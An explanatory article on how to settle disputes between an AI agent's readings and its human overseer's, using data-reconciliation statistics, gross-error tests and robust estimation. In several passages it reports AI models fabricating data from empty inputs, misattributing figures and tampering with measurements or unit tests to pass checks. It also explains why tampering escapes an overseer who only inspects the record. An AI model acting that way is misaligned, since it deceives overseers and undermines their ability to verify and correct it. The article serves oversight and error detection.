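# When an AI and Its Human Overseer Disagree About What the Data Show

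## What can be wrong when two readings differ

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task over many steps, often without a person approving each one. Some agents now read instruments, logs and images and report what they find to an overseer, the person or team responsible for checking the agent and able to correct or stop it. Sometimes the overseer also looks and gets a different value for, say, a flow rate in a factory, an entry in a server log or a spot on an X-ray. Somebody then has to work out whether the agent, the person or the instrument is wrong, and what to do in the meantime. Chemical engineers have studied part of this problem since 1961, when Kuehn and Davidson published the first paper on making a plant's measurements consistent with one another, according to Greg Stanley and Associates' *A Guide to Data Reconciliation*. The engineers had to consider miscalibrated meters and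 leaks, but not the possibility that one of the parties might be making figures up.

Suppose a plant has one feed pipe that splits into two product pipes. An AI agent reads an electronic flow transmitter on the feed pipe and reports 100 tonnes an hour. Its overseer reads 90 on a dial mounted on the same pipe. The meters on the two product pipes show 60 and 41. Readings vary a little even when an instrument works properly, and the standard deviation measures how much. Roughly two readings in three fall within one standard deviation of the true value, and 19 in 20 fall within two. The standard deviation is 2 tonnes an hour for each feed instrument and 1 for each product meter.

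*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model that reads pressure gauges, level indicators and digital displays from photographs taken by Spot, a walking robot made by Boston Dynamics. The model zooms in on the gauge, marks points on it and runs code to work out proportions and intervals. In their test, it succeeded on 93% of instrument readings, compared with 23% for its predecessor, but still got about one reading in fourteen wrong.

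### Three questions inside one dispute

A record is what a sensor stored or displayed, and a reading is what a person or an AI reports after looking at it. This distinction separates the disagreement over 100 and 90 into three questions: what value the record contains, whether that value is true, and what it means for the plant.

Looking again can settle what is in the record, provided that both parties looked at the same one. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, write each measurement as the true value plus an error. Their data go from the meters to a computer automatically, so they need no term for a reader. With an AI and a person in the chain, there has to be one:

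reading = true value + sensor error + reading error

If both parties read the transmitter, the true value and the sensor error are the same for each of them and drop out on subtraction:

AI's reading − overseer's reading = AI's reading error − overseer's reading error

A gap of 10 can then come only from how someone read or reported the number, and a photograph or a third reader will usually settle it. But if the transmitter runs 10 too high and both parties read it correctly, they will agree on a wrong number, so agreement between two readers of the same record is no evidence about the sensor.

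In the running example the two used different instruments, and more is left over:

AI's reading − overseer's reading = (transmitter error − dial error) + (AI's reading error − overseer's reading error)

The overseer can now reread the dial ten times, get 90 each time, and learn nothing more about the flow. The same is true of the agent and its transmitter. Swapping instruments helps somewhat. If the overseer also reads 100 on the transmitter and the agent also reads 90 on the dial, reading errors are unlikely, and the difference is between the two instruments, which more careful reading can't resolve.

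An AI and its overseer can accept the same record as true and still disagree about what it means. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) distinguishes divergence, where two parties judge the same thing differently, from misalignment, where they represent the thing itself differently. One of its examples is the dispute over whether the Earth or the sun is at the centre of the solar system. Stars appear the same size all year. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre took this as confirmation, since the Earth would then stay at a constant distance from the stars. Those who put the sun there also took it as confirmation, because they thought the stars were so far away that the Earth's movement would make no visible difference.

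The agent and the overseer at the plant may also mean different things by "feed". Suppose the agent counts wet material and the overseer thinks in dry tonnes. If a tenth of the feed is water, 100 wet tonnes are 90 dry ones, and more meter readings won't resolve the difference. Somebody has to ask what each of them is counting. More data can even widen a disagreement. Oktar and colleagues describe two people who listen to the same source, one expecting it to be right and the other expecting it to be wrong, so that each new statement moves their beliefs in opposite directions. Similarly, an overseer who already suspects the agent of cheating may take each further confirmation from the agent as another reason for suspicion.

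### The possible faults

Two sound instruments normally differ a little because each has random error, a small scatter around the true value that averages out to zero over many readings. A good transmitter on a steady flow of 100 might show 99, then 102, then 98. A gross error is too large or too systematic to be scatter, such as a dial always reading 10 too low. Greg Stanley and Associates also count a wrong assumption about the plant as a gross error, for example when there is an unexpected leak.

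The difference between two independent instruments with standard deviations of 2 has a standard deviation of about 2.8, the square root of 8. A gap of 10 is some three and a half times that, and scatter alone would produce one so wide about four times in 10,000. So scatter is a poor explanation here, and the better candidates are these:

| What is wrong | How it could produce 100 against 90 |
|---|---|
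| AI misreading | The transmitter shows 90 and the agent takes it for 100 |
| AI misreport | The agent never read the transmitter, or passes on a figure from another pipe |
| Human misreading | The dial shows 100 and the overseer takes it for 90 |
| Sensor fault | The dial runs 10 low, or the transmitter 10 high |
| Falsified data | An intruder, or the agent itself, has made the transmitter show a false 100 |
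| Wrong assumption about the plant | An open bypass, missing from the drawings, carries 10 tonnes an hour around the dial and rejoins the pipe before the split |
| Nothing | The agent reports the average for the past hour, the overseer the value at this moment |

More than one of these can be true at once, and knowing the true flow wouldn't be enough to pick a row. The product meters add up to 101, which seems to support the agent. But even if the flow really were 100, the overseer might have misread a good dial, correctly read a bad one, or, if the bypass was open, correctly read a good dial that measured only the material passing through it.

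An AI can misread data or misreport it. *Lost in Motion* (Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from OpenAI and Google on videos of three instruments with moving pointers. A frequent misreading was a flat line, in which the model kept giving an old value while the pointer moved. In a misreport, the figure does not come from the record that the agent cites for it. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that carry out scientific work, included three scenarios with an empty source file, and in all three every model made up data and delivered a substantial report. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) separates such invented numbers from misattributed ones, which are real but belong to a different experiment, metric or run. An investigator should be able to find a misattributed 100 in the plant's logs, under another pipe or hour, but an invented one may not be there.

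People also misread instruments. Some gauges have several needles, each for a different decimal place, and the reader must combine them. Anyone who looks at a dial from the side sees the needle against the wrong mark.

A faulty sensor often leaves evidence beyond the disputed reading. Greg Stanley and Associates note that a stuck sensor's readings lose their normal jitter, so their standard deviation over a short period falls close to zero. If an automatic controller depends on that sensor, the controller's output may also run to its maximum or minimum, because its corrections don't change the measurement. If the output does this while the sensor's readings jitter normally, that suggests a stuck valve rather than a faulty sensor.

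Mistakes about the plant's layout are easy to overlook because every instrument may be working and everyone may be reading the data correctly. Tamhane and Mah start from the principle that, in a steady state without a chemical reaction, the flow into a junction equals the flow out. Checking meters against one another requires equations of this kind, and those equations depend on someone's understanding of how the pipes connect. If that understanding omits a bypass, correct arithmetic will make a working meter look faulty.

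Sometimes two readings differ and neither is wrong. Tamhane and Mah mention that plants use snapshots for control and averages over a period such as 60 minutes for judging performance. If the flow fell evenly from 110 to 90 during the past hour, the average is 100 and the latest value is 90. Readings can also differ because they come from different places or versions. Two doctors with different X-ray views of one chest may disagree about whether a spot is visible and both be right. An overseer who opens a log after a colleague has corrected it will not find the entry that the agent quoted. Comparing timestamps, instrument labels and file versions takes little time, so it makes sense to do it before accusing anyone.

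Falsified data are a harder case, because the instrument may be working perfectly. In spoofing, an outsider feeds false signals to a sensor or its data link. The best-known target is satellite navigation. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) describes transmitters that drown out the real GPS signal with a stronger counterfeit, from which a ship's receiver calculates a false position. In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea after its displayed position jumped far to the south. Anna Raymaker, writing for Georgia Tech (2026), stresses that a receiver in this situation has not malfunctioned. Sailors told her and her colleagues that they find it difficult to tell interference from broken equipment.

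In measurement tampering, the supervised AI itself alters measurements so that the result looks good when it is not. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a coding model rewarded in training for passing unit tests, which are small automatic checks on a program. The model may force the tests to pass and leave the program broken. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that have since done this in practice, raising their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code, among other tricks.

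An agent can report a false 100 by misreporting the record or by tampering with it. An overseer who opens the record will catch a misreport, because the record is intact and differs from the agent's number, but will not catch tampering, because the altered record matches that number.

### Why neither party can win by default

One alternative to going through the list is to decide in advance whose reading counts. A fixed rule is easy to apply, and everyone knows what to expect. It can also seem safe if one reader is clearly better than the other.

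An overseer can be wrong far more often in disputes than across all readings. Suppose that both parties look at the same gauge, that the agent is right 93% of the time, as in Graesser and Xu's test, and that the overseer is right 97% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and never the same. They will then disagree on about 9.8% of readings. Only the overseer is right in 6.8% of all readings, only the agent in 2.8%, and neither in 0.2%. Always accepting the overseer's value would therefore mean accepting a wrong one in about 31% of disputes, although the overseer errs on just 3% of readings. The 97% is invented, but the effect does not depend much on the exact figure. When two readers are both good and seldom make the same mistake, nearly all the better one's mistakes lead to disputes. If the parties use different instruments, the better reader may also be wrong because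 its dial is stuck.

A rule that favours the AI's reading would also let an agent that had tampered with its instrument win every disagreement. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of coding agents that game their tests, advises organisations to treat "all tests pass" as a claim to verify, not as evidence. But an overseer who dismissed whatever agents report would have missed warnings in the same study. Two of Anthropic's Claude models, under the same pressure as the others, reported the conflict in their tasks in 238 of 240 episodes.

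Averaging the two numbers does not help either. If one of them is right, 95 is wrong, and adopting it also distracts the parties from the fault they should be looking for.

Even without a rule, people tend to favor one side. Oktar and colleagues note that people who receive advice typically give too much weight to their own judgment. The EU's AI Act addresses the opposite tendency, automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's output. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the Act requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to remain aware of this bias, monitor the system, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, says the high-risk rules apply from December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August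 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An overseer can hold these powers to act without being right about the number. In the plant, the overseer may be entitled to shut off the feed because the dial shows 90, even if the dial later turns out to have been stuck.

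## How redundant measurements expose a faulty one

The feed should equal the total of the two product meters, which is 101, so the plant can check both feed readings against that total without first deciding whom to believe. Chemical engineers call this redundancy, meaning that the plant has more measurements than it needs to determine the flows. Any two of the three flows give the third, so one feed instrument and two product meters provide one spare measurement, and the second feed instrument provides another.

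### Restoring the balance

The overseer's dial can be left aside for now. The transmitter shows 100 tonnes an hour entering the plant, and the product meters show 60 and 41 leaving it, which is one tonne an hour more than enters. That is impossible, so at least one of the three readings is wrong, and probably all of them are slightly off.

Reconciliation closes the gap by adjusting every measurement, the less precise ones more. If the meters' errors are independent, each adjustment is proportional to the meter's variance, the square of its standard deviation. The variance is 4 for the transmitter and 1 for each product meter, so the transmitter's reading changes by four sixths of the missing tonne and each product meter's by one sixth. The reconciled flows balance at 100.67, 59.83 and 40.83.

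Of all the sets of flows that balance, this one lies closest to the measurements, if one divides each adjustment by the meter's standard deviation, squares it and adds up the squares. Statisticians call the method weighted least squares. For a whole plant, Tamhane and Mah start from two equations, given here in slightly simpler notation:

y = x + e  and  Cx = d

The first one states that the measurements y are the true values x plus errors e, and the second that the true values obey the balances. The reconciled values x̂ are then

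x̂ = y − ΣCᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹(Cy − d)

- C has one row for each balance, with +1 for a stream that flows in, −1 for one that flows out and 0 for the rest. Here it is the single row (1, −1, −1). The raised T turns rows into columns.
- d is what each balance should come to, normally 0. Cy − d is therefore the list of imbalances, here just −1.
- Σ holds the variances of the meters, and also records whether the errors of any two meters tend to move together.
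- CΣCᵀ is the variance that scatter alone would give the imbalances, here 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. Multiplying by its inverse puts each imbalance in proportion to what one should expect.
- ΣCᵀ hands the correction back to the individual meters, and gives more of it to the imprecise ones.

The reconciled feed is also more certain than the transmitter's reading, with a standard deviation of 1.15 instead of 2, because the product meters add information about the same flow. Nuclear plants can use this kind of gain to produce more power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits the heat that each reactor may produce, and operators estimate that heat mainly from the flow and temperature of the feedwater. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation by the Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation* gives the example of a reactor with a limit of 3,500 megawatts. If the estimate is uncertain by 2%, the safety analysis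 has to cover 3,570 megawatts. An operator who reduced the uncertainty to 0.6% could ask for a limit of 3,549 megawatts under the same analysis. Operators have usually reduced the uncertainty by installing a better flow meter, but reconciliation can do this with instruments that the plant already has. Nuclear News' *GSE Solutions gives talk on enabling uprates* (2026) reports on a webinar about the first such projects.

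### Streams that nobody measures

Plants rarely have a meter on every pipe. An unmetered flow enters the balances as an unknown, and engineers have to remove it before they can compare the meters with one another. On a diagram of the pipe network, they can treat two units joined by an unmetered pipe as one larger unit and write a single balance around it. The unmetered flow is now inside the larger unit, so it no longer appears in the balance. They repeat this until every remaining pipe has a meter.

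The algebraic version also covers balances of heat or of individual chemicals. With u for the unmeasured values, the balances are Au + Bx = c. Multiplying them by a matrix P with PA = 0 removes u and leaves PBx = Pc, which has the form Cx = d that the reconciliation formula requires. One of Tamhane and Mah's examples has ten units and junctions, ten metered streams and six unmetered ones. Eliminating the unmetered streams reduces its ten balances to five. One meter also drops out, because both ends of its pipe lie inside the same merged block and no remaining balance can check it.

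Once the metered flows are reconciled, the original balances may also determine the unmetered ones. An unmetered flow can be calculated unless its pipe is part of a closed loop of unmetered pipes. An extra five tonnes an hour could circulate around such a loop and every unit would still balance. Three of the six unmetered streams in the example form a loop, so their flows can't be calculated, however accurate the meters are. The outside world counts as a unit for this purpose, so if neither product pipe had a meter, the feed would determine only the sum of the two product flows.

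A value can be computed without being checked. Suppose the plant had only the transmitter and the first product meter. Operators could calculate the second product as 100 − 60 = 40, but this would use the only balance, leaving none to check the readings. If the transmitter were off by 10, the result would be off by 10 too.

### Three tests for a gross error

Reconciled numbers balance even when a meter is broken. With the dial's 90 in place of the transmitter's 100, the same arithmetic gives 97.33, 58.17 and 39.17, which still balance to within rounding. Large adjustments should arouse suspicion, and Tamhane and Mah describe three tests of whether scatter could plausibly account for them.

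| Test | Statistic | Threshold | What a positive result permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global | χ² = wᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹w, where w = Cy − d is the list of imbalances | Upper 5% point of the chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each balance | There is a gross error somewhere, or a balance is wrong |
| Nodal | Each imbalance divided by its standard deviation | Normal distribution, corrected for the number of balances | A meter in this balance is wrong, or there is a leak or a mistaken equation here |
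| Measurement | z: each adjustment divided by its standard deviation | Normal distribution, corrected for the number of meters | This meter is a suspect, provided that the balances are right |

The global statistic is the sum of the squared imbalances, scaled by what scatter would produce. When the meters' errors are independent, it equals the sum of the squares of the adjustments, with each adjustment measured in its meter's standard deviations. At the 5% level, a plant whose instruments are all sound will still set off the alarm one time in twenty.

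Testing many meters separately raises the chance of a false alarm, so the threshold for flagging each one has to be higher. It would be 1.96 standard deviations for a single meter, and it is 2.49 for four. A meter whose result is below the threshold may still be faulty, because a small bias, or a large one in a part of the plant with little redundancy, can go undetected.

### Four meters and two suspects

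Tamhane and Mah try all three tests on an example that D. L. Ripps published in 1965. Two streams enter a process unit and two leave it. Each stream has a meter and consists of three chemicals in known proportions, which gives three balances. The flows below are in thousands of pound-moles an hour, and z is positive where reconciliation raised the measurement.

| Stream | Measured | Standard deviation | Reconciled | z | χ² without this meter |
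|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in) | 0.1858 | 0.017 | 0.1676 | −1.08 | 7.295 |
| 2 (in) | 4.7935 | 0.050 | 4.8593 | 2.73 | 0.964 |
| 3 (out) | 1.2295 | 0.024 | 1.1730 | −2.62 | 1.570 |
| 4 (out) | 3.8800 | 0.200 | 3.8538 | −0.13 | 8.437 |

With all four meters, χ² is 8.455, which is above the threshold of 7.815 for three balances, so the global test indicates that something is wrong. In the measurement test, the statistics for meters 2 and 3 exceed the threshold of 2.491, and those for the other two don't.

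Deleting the meters one at a time identifies the same suspects. Deleting a meter means treating its stream as unmeasured, which uses up one balance and lowers the threshold to 5.992. The remaining data agree if meter 2 or meter 3 is deleted, but still conflict if meter 1 or meter 4 is, and deleting meter 4 barely changes χ².

Given the compositions, the balances fix the ratio of the four flows at 1 : 29 : 7 : 23, so each meter's reading gives a separate estimate of the flow in stream 1. The estimate is 0.165 from meter 2 and 0.176 from meter 3. These are the two most precise estimates, and they differ by 2.7 standard deviations. Meters 1 and 4 are too imprecise to strongly support either one.

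Deleting meters in pairs is riskier. Five of the six possible pairs bring χ² below the new threshold of 3.843, and the lowest value, 0.147, comes from deleting meters 1 and 3. A program that searched for the best-fitting pair would flag meter 1, although removing meter 1 alone barely changes χ². Tamhane and Mah therefore recommend trying single deletions first. They conclude that meters 2 and 3 may both contain gross errors and leave the decision to the process engineer. Since removing either one is enough to pass the test, a single faulty meter would also explain the data.

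The nodal test misses the problem because the three imbalances are 0.47, 0.24 and 1.26 standard deviations, all unremarkable. Tamhane and Mah attribute this to the errors in streams 2 and 3 roughly cancelling. If a feed meter and a product meter both read 5 too high, for example, the imbalance between them doesn't change.

It is less clear whether this happened here. After deleting both suspect measurements, Tamhane and Mah give 4.6242 and 1.0201 as the flows in streams 2 and 3, but these values satisfy only two of the three balances. Solving all three gives about 4.995 and 1.206. Meter 2 would then read low and meter 3 slightly high, and their errors would add up because one stream enters and the other leaves. Meter 4's imprecision is a sufficient explanation, because it accounts for between 63% and 95% of the variance of each imbalance, so a single balance can hide a considerable error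 in the other meters. The measurement test combines all three balances, so one imprecise meter is less likely to mask errors in the others.

### The dispute over the feed

The agent's reading of 100 is 1 below the 101 calculated from the products, and the overseer's reading of 90 is 11 below. Both gaps have a standard deviation of 2.45, the square root of 4 + 1 + 1, so z is about −0.4 for the agent's reading and about −4.5 for the overseer's. With two comparisons, the threshold is 2.24. Scatter would produce a gap as wide as the overseer's less than once in 100,000 trials.

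Reconciling all four instruments together again makes the dial the most suspect. The estimate of the feed is 98.0, and χ² is 21.5, above the threshold of 5.99 for two balances. The z values, negative for readings that look too low, are 1.2 for the transmitter, −4.6 for the dial and 3.0 for each product meter. The threshold for z is about 2.4 in either direction, so the test also flags both product meters. This effect is called smearing, in which one bad reading pulls the estimate towards itself and makes good readings look wrong.

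Removing one instrument at a time shows which is faulty. Without the dial, χ² falls to 0.17, well below the threshold of 3.84 for the single remaining balance. It stays at 20.2 when the transmitter is removed and at 12.5 when either product meter is removed. The remaining readings agree only when the dial is left out, and the best estimate of the feed is then 100.67.

So the evidence favours the agent's number, without assuming that either agents or people read better. The calculation places the error in the overseer's reading of 90, but we can't tell from it whether the dial was stuck, the overseer misread it, or a bypass around it was open.

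### What the verdict rests on

All of this assumes that the balance holds, with no leak, build-up or unmapped bypass. Leaving out equations also weakens the check, because there is less to compare the measurements against. In an ammonia plant that Tamhane and Mah analyse, χ² is 15.78, well above the threshold. Without three of the 17 equations, χ² falls to 0.08 and every test passes.

The sizes of the random errors matter just as much. If all four instruments in the running example had twice the stated standard deviation, χ² would be 5.4, and the global test would not detect a fault. Plants usually have to estimate standard deviations from past data. Tamhane and Mah warn that this is harder than it looks, because successive readings of one meter tend to be similar.

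This reasoning also assumes that gross errors are few. If the true feed is 90, the dial is right, and the transmitter and at least one product meter must be wrong by about 10 in the same direction. When each instrument fails independently 1% of the time, two particular failures together are about 100 times less likely than a failure of the dial alone. That is a good reason to blame the dial, but only if the failures are in fact independent.

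Meters don't always fail independently. Özyurt and Pike (2004), in *Theory and practice of simultaneous data reconciliation and gross error detection*, analysed data from a sulphuric acid plant in Louisiana and found four flow readings in error at once. The plant had calibrated all four from the same two sources, the discharge pressure of a compressor and the speed of a turbine. A fault in either source would affect all four readings, so it would be a mistake to count them as four independent measurements.

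Finally, the tests' probabilities assume that errors are accidental. Someone who could alter several meters could make false readings balance.

### When several meters are wrong

When more than one meter may be faulty, the usual approach is serial elimination. The program reconciles the data, removes the measurement with the largest z if that z exceeds the threshold, and repeats with the rest until no z exceeds it. Electricity grid operators use the same procedure, called the largest normalised residual test, and *JuliaGrid* (2025), an open-source program for estimating the state of a grid, includes it. Each removal reduces redundancy, and smearing can cause the program to remove a sound meter before a faulty one.

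Robust estimators are designed to prevent smearing. Weighted least squares penalizes the square of each adjustment, so a bad reading's pull on the result grows without limit as the reading gets further off. Its breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far, is close to zero. A robust estimator replaces the square with a penalty that rises more slowly, such as one based on the Cauchy distribution, which rises only as a logarithm. In the form that Özyurt and Pike use, a reading's pull is greatest at 2.4 standard deviations and weakens beyond that. In the running example, with all four instruments included, this estimator gives a feed of about 100.0, compared with 98.0 for least squares. It still uses the dial, but with less than a fifth of its normal weight.

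Özyurt and Pike compared eight methods on simulated plants whose true flows they knew. They added gross errors to some of the measurements and drew half of the ordinary errors from a distribution with far more extreme values than the normal distribution, so the usual assumptions didn't quite hold. The table gives the results for three of the methods at their more sensitive settings. "Error removed" is the average reduction in total squared error, relative to the raw measurements.

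| Simulated plant | Method | Gross errors found | Sound meters accused per run | Error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam system, 28 meters, about 7 faulty | Least squares | 76% | 7.6 | 41% |
| | Serial elimination | 68% | 1.4 | 56% |
| | Cauchy | 72% | 2.3 | 53% |
| Sulphuric acid plant, 43 meters, 6 to 7 faulty | Least squares | 88% | 6.7 | 64% |
| | Serial elimination | 84% | 3.1 | 72% |
| | Cauchy | 89% | 4.9 | 76% |
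| Heat exchangers, 16 meters, 2 to 3 faulty | Least squares | 47% | 2.1 | 4% |
| | Serial elimination | 25% | 0.9 | 3% |
| | Cauchy | 35% | 0.8 | 15% |

Least squares finds many of the faulty meters partly because it flags so many meters. On the steam system, about three in five of its flags fell on sound meters, compared with roughly one in five for serial elimination. The Cauchy method performed almost as well as serial elimination there and needed only one calculation, while serial elimination needed seven on average. No method did well on the heat exchangers. The best of the eight found 61% of the errors, and another made the data worse on average.

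An overseer who used such a test to decide whether an agent had misreported would therefore have to expect some false accusations, and more of them as the number of faults grew. There may well be many faults. In the real data from the sulphuric acid plant, the methods that performed best in simulation found between 9 and 13 gross errors among the 43 measurements at one operating point.

How long an error lasts also matters. Llanos, Sánchez and Maronna (2017), in *Classification of Systematic Measurement Errors Within the Framework of Robust Data Reconciliation*, tested robust estimators on a seven-stream network, using the last 20 readings from each meter. The mean squared error was about 0.031 with ordinary scatter alone. Isolated outliers raised it only to 0.036, but roughly the same number of bad readings, arranged as lasting biases and drifts, raised it to 0.51.

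A robust estimator can discount one wild reading when the other 19 from the same meter are good, but if the meter has been inaccurate for an hour, most of its readings are wrong and agree with each other. This would be true of the dial in the running example if it were stuck. Llanos and colleagues add a step that looks for runs of suspicious readings and fits a line through them. A level line indicates a constant bias, which the program can subtract until somebody repairs the sensor, and a sloping line indicates drift.

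### Reconciliation with machine learning

Recent work replaces parts of this procedure with trained models, but these are no less exposed to bad data. *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* (2025) describes a neural network that estimates the state of an electricity grid. Its accuracy dropped markedly when between 10% and 50% of its inputs were bad. Errors stayed low when a conventional statistical test detected and corrected bad inputs before they reached the network.

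The kind of bad data also matters. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) builds a robust estimator into a neural network, and raising the share of wild readings from 15% to 30% hardly affected it. False zeros from failed terminals were harder to handle on large grids. Unlike a missing reading, which only removes a constraint, a false zero adds a wrong one.

A neural network can learn to balance the measurements when the physics is known but the equations are hard to work with. *Self-verifying time-resolved multicomponent gas analysis from raw sensor signals* (2026) uses twelve sensor channels that respond to a mixture of water and ethanol vapour. The network estimates the gas concentrations and, under the same physical constraints, reconstructs the signals the sensors should have given. If one channel is corrupt, its signal no longer matches the reconstruction, and this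 mismatch, which is effectively a residual, shows which channel is at fault.

Classical reconciliation treats every set of flows that balances as equally likely before the measurements come in, though in real systems some sets are more common than others. European grid operators publish their generation, consumption and cross-border flows, and the figures for a zone sometimes fail to balance by thousands of megawatts. In *Reconciling European Electricity Data with Diffusion Priors Learned from Observations Alone*, Pirlet, Bolland and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, to learn which combinations of these figures are typical.

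On a simulated system of 35 zones, the typical error was 141 megawatts in the raw data, 104 after weighted least squares and 79 with the learned model. The learned model's advantage was larger when six zones stopped reporting their generation. The balance determines a zone's total but not how much comes from wind or gas, and without those reports least squares was off by more than 5,000 megawatts, while the learned model was off by about 1,000. The simulated errors were independent and unbiased. Real operators' figures contain biases, and Pirlet and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure can't remove them. If an operator has always reported 10% too much, the model will learn the inflated figures as normal.

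A different use of AI addresses the problem of the four flow readings with a common source. Two sensors may move together because they track the same process or because one is calculated from the other, and we can't always tell which from the readings alone. In *LLM-Guided Measurement Credibility Correction for Trustworthy Industrial Process Inference*, Zong, Jia and He (2026) have a language model read the plant's documents in advance and describe where each measurement comes from. A small numerical program uses these descriptions to choose which sensors can be used to check which others. It then predicts each reading from other sensors only, and corrects a reading that is unusually far from its prediction. If many readings are off at once, the program holds back on corrections because the plant itself may have changed.

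The corrections reduced the error of industrial forecasts by an average of 31% on real test data, and by 80% where Zong and colleagues had deliberately corrupted the inputs. The language model never receives the live data, so it can't alter a reading. But the scheme depends on the documents, and two sensors could still appear independent if they share a calibration source that nobody wrote down.

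## When an error is visible but cannot be assigned

The case for the agent's reading of 100 rested on the two product meters. Without them, we can only check whether the transmitter and the dial show the same flow. The gap of 10 tonnes an hour gives a z of about 3.5, so at least one reading is clearly wrong. But reconciliation now moves both readings by 5, to 95, and the measurement test flags both with the same z. We can detect the error, but it isn't identifiable, because the data don't let us assign it to one source.

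Knowing which instrument is more precise doesn't show which one is faulty, because a standard deviation describes how much a working instrument's readings scatter, not how likely it is to break. If the transmitter had a standard deviation of 1 and the dial a standard deviation of 3, reconciliation would give 99, moving the transmitter's reading by 1 and the dial's by 9. But z would be 3.2 for both, since a less precise instrument is expected to need a larger adjustment.

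### Why some meters always tie

In the matrix C, each meter has a column that shows how its flow enters each balance. Tamhane and Mah prove that two meters always have z values of the same size if one column is a multiple of the other, and only then. The size of z for meter i is

|zᵢ| = |cᵢᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹w| / √(cᵢᵀ(CΣCᵀ)⁻¹cᵢ)

where cᵢ is the meter's column and w is the list of imbalances. If we multiply the column by −3, the top and the bottom of the fraction both triple and the result stays the same. If neither column is a multiple of the other, some sets of readings will give the two meters different values, so the test has a chance of separating them.

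With a single balance, each column is one number, so all the meters tie. Tamhane and Mah show this with Ripps's four meters, where the balances for the three chemicals pointed to meters 2 and 3. If the plant had checked only that total inflow equalled total outflow, the imbalance would have been 0.130, with a standard deviation of 0.208. All four meters would then have had a z of 0.625, which is far below any threshold, so the plant would have missed the error.

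Ties also occur in networks with several balances. In the dispute over the feed, with all four instruments included, both product meters had a z of 3.0, and removing either one left χ² at 12.5. Their columns are identical because both pipes run from the same junction out of the network. If one product meter had been faulty, the readings could have shown that neither feed instrument was at fault, but not which product meter to repair.

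Sometimes knowledge from outside the statistics breaks a tie. In Tamhane and Mah's ammonia plant, one meter measures the hydrogen in the feed, and another measures the unused hydrogen leaving the separator, most of which returns to the reactor. The two meters' columns become multiples of each other only after the unmeasured streams drop out of the balances. Both meters have a z of 3.92, and removing either one reduces χ² from 15.78 to 0.29.

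The feed meter shows 89 moles of hydrogen a second. The plant's ammonia production should use 93, and another 4 should escape through a purge that releases about 2% of the recirculating gas, so about 8 moles a second are unaccounted for. If the feed meter is wrong, the true feed is about 98, which is reasonable. If the other meter is wrong, correcting its reading has to close the whole gap through the 2% purge, and reconciliation changes the flow from 205 to −273. A negative flow is impossible, so Tamhane and Mah suspect the feed meter. Least squares alone would not have ruled out the negative flow, because the formula doesn't require flows to be positive.

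### A leak that makes both readings right

Suppose the product meters show 55 and 36 instead of 60 and 41, and the transmitter is upstream of the dial. The products add up to 91, which appears to support the overseer. For all four instruments together, χ² is 16.5, above the threshold of 5.99. The table shows how well each single-fault explanation fits the readings, with a threshold of 3.84 for each.

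| Single fault | Remaining χ² | What the explanation implies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's 100 is wrong | 0.17 | About 90.7 tonnes an hour flow through the whole feed pipe |
| The pipe leaks between the transmitter and the dial | 0.17 | 100 tonnes pass the transmitter, 90.7 pass the dial and 9.3 escape |
| One product meter is wrong | 12.5 | The feed is about 95, and both feed instruments are off by 5 |
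| The overseer's 90 is wrong | 13.5 | The feed is about 94, and the transmitter and the product meters still conflict |

The first two explanations would fit equally well whatever the instruments showed, because an unknown leak at that point enters the balances in the same way as an unknown error in the transmitter. This is another case of one column being a multiple of the other. If there is a leak, both readings are right, and an overseer who concluded from the product meters that the agent had misread would be dismissing the only reading that shows how much material enters the pipe.

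The balances can't show why the agent's 100 might be wrong, either. Opening the transmitter's record would reveal a misreading, but it wouldn't distinguish a biased transmitter from an altered signal.

To distinguish a biased transmitter from a leak, the operators could briefly close a valve upstream of both instruments. A transmitter that always reads 9 too high would then show 9, while an accurate one would show zero. This wouldn't catch a transmitter that always reads 10% too high, because it would also show zero when nothing is flowing. To check for that kind of error, they could clamp a portable meter to the pipe next to the transmitter.

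### What a history of paired readings adds

If the agent and the overseer have read the same feed many times, their past readings contain more information than a single dispute. In 1948 the statistician Frank Grubbs showed how to estimate the random error of each of two instruments without knowing any of the true values. When the flow rises, both readers should report more, while their errors should be unrelated to each other and to the flow. The covariance of the two series, which measures how far they move together, then equals the variance of the true flow. Any further variance in a reader's figures is error:

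error variance of the agent = variance of the agent's readings − covariance of the two series

Suppose the agent's readings have a variance of 40, the overseer's have a variance of 45, and the covariance is 36. The error variances are then 4 for the agent and 9 for the overseer. The dial's scatter accounts for 4 of the overseer's 9, and the other 5 come from reading the needle by eye.

The estimates require a lot of data because each is a small difference between two large numbers. With 20 pairs of readings, the estimate of 4 for the agent's error variance would have a standard error of about 5.3, so it could easily have come out negative. It takes about 500 pairs to reduce the standard error to 1.

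However, we cannot tell which reader has a constant bias, no matter how much data we collect. Adding 10 to each of the agent's readings changes the average gap between the two readers, but not the variance of the agent's readings or their covariance with the overseer's. After 100 pairs we would know the gap to within one tonne an hour, but not whether the agent was 10 too high, the overseer was 10 too low, or each was off by 5.

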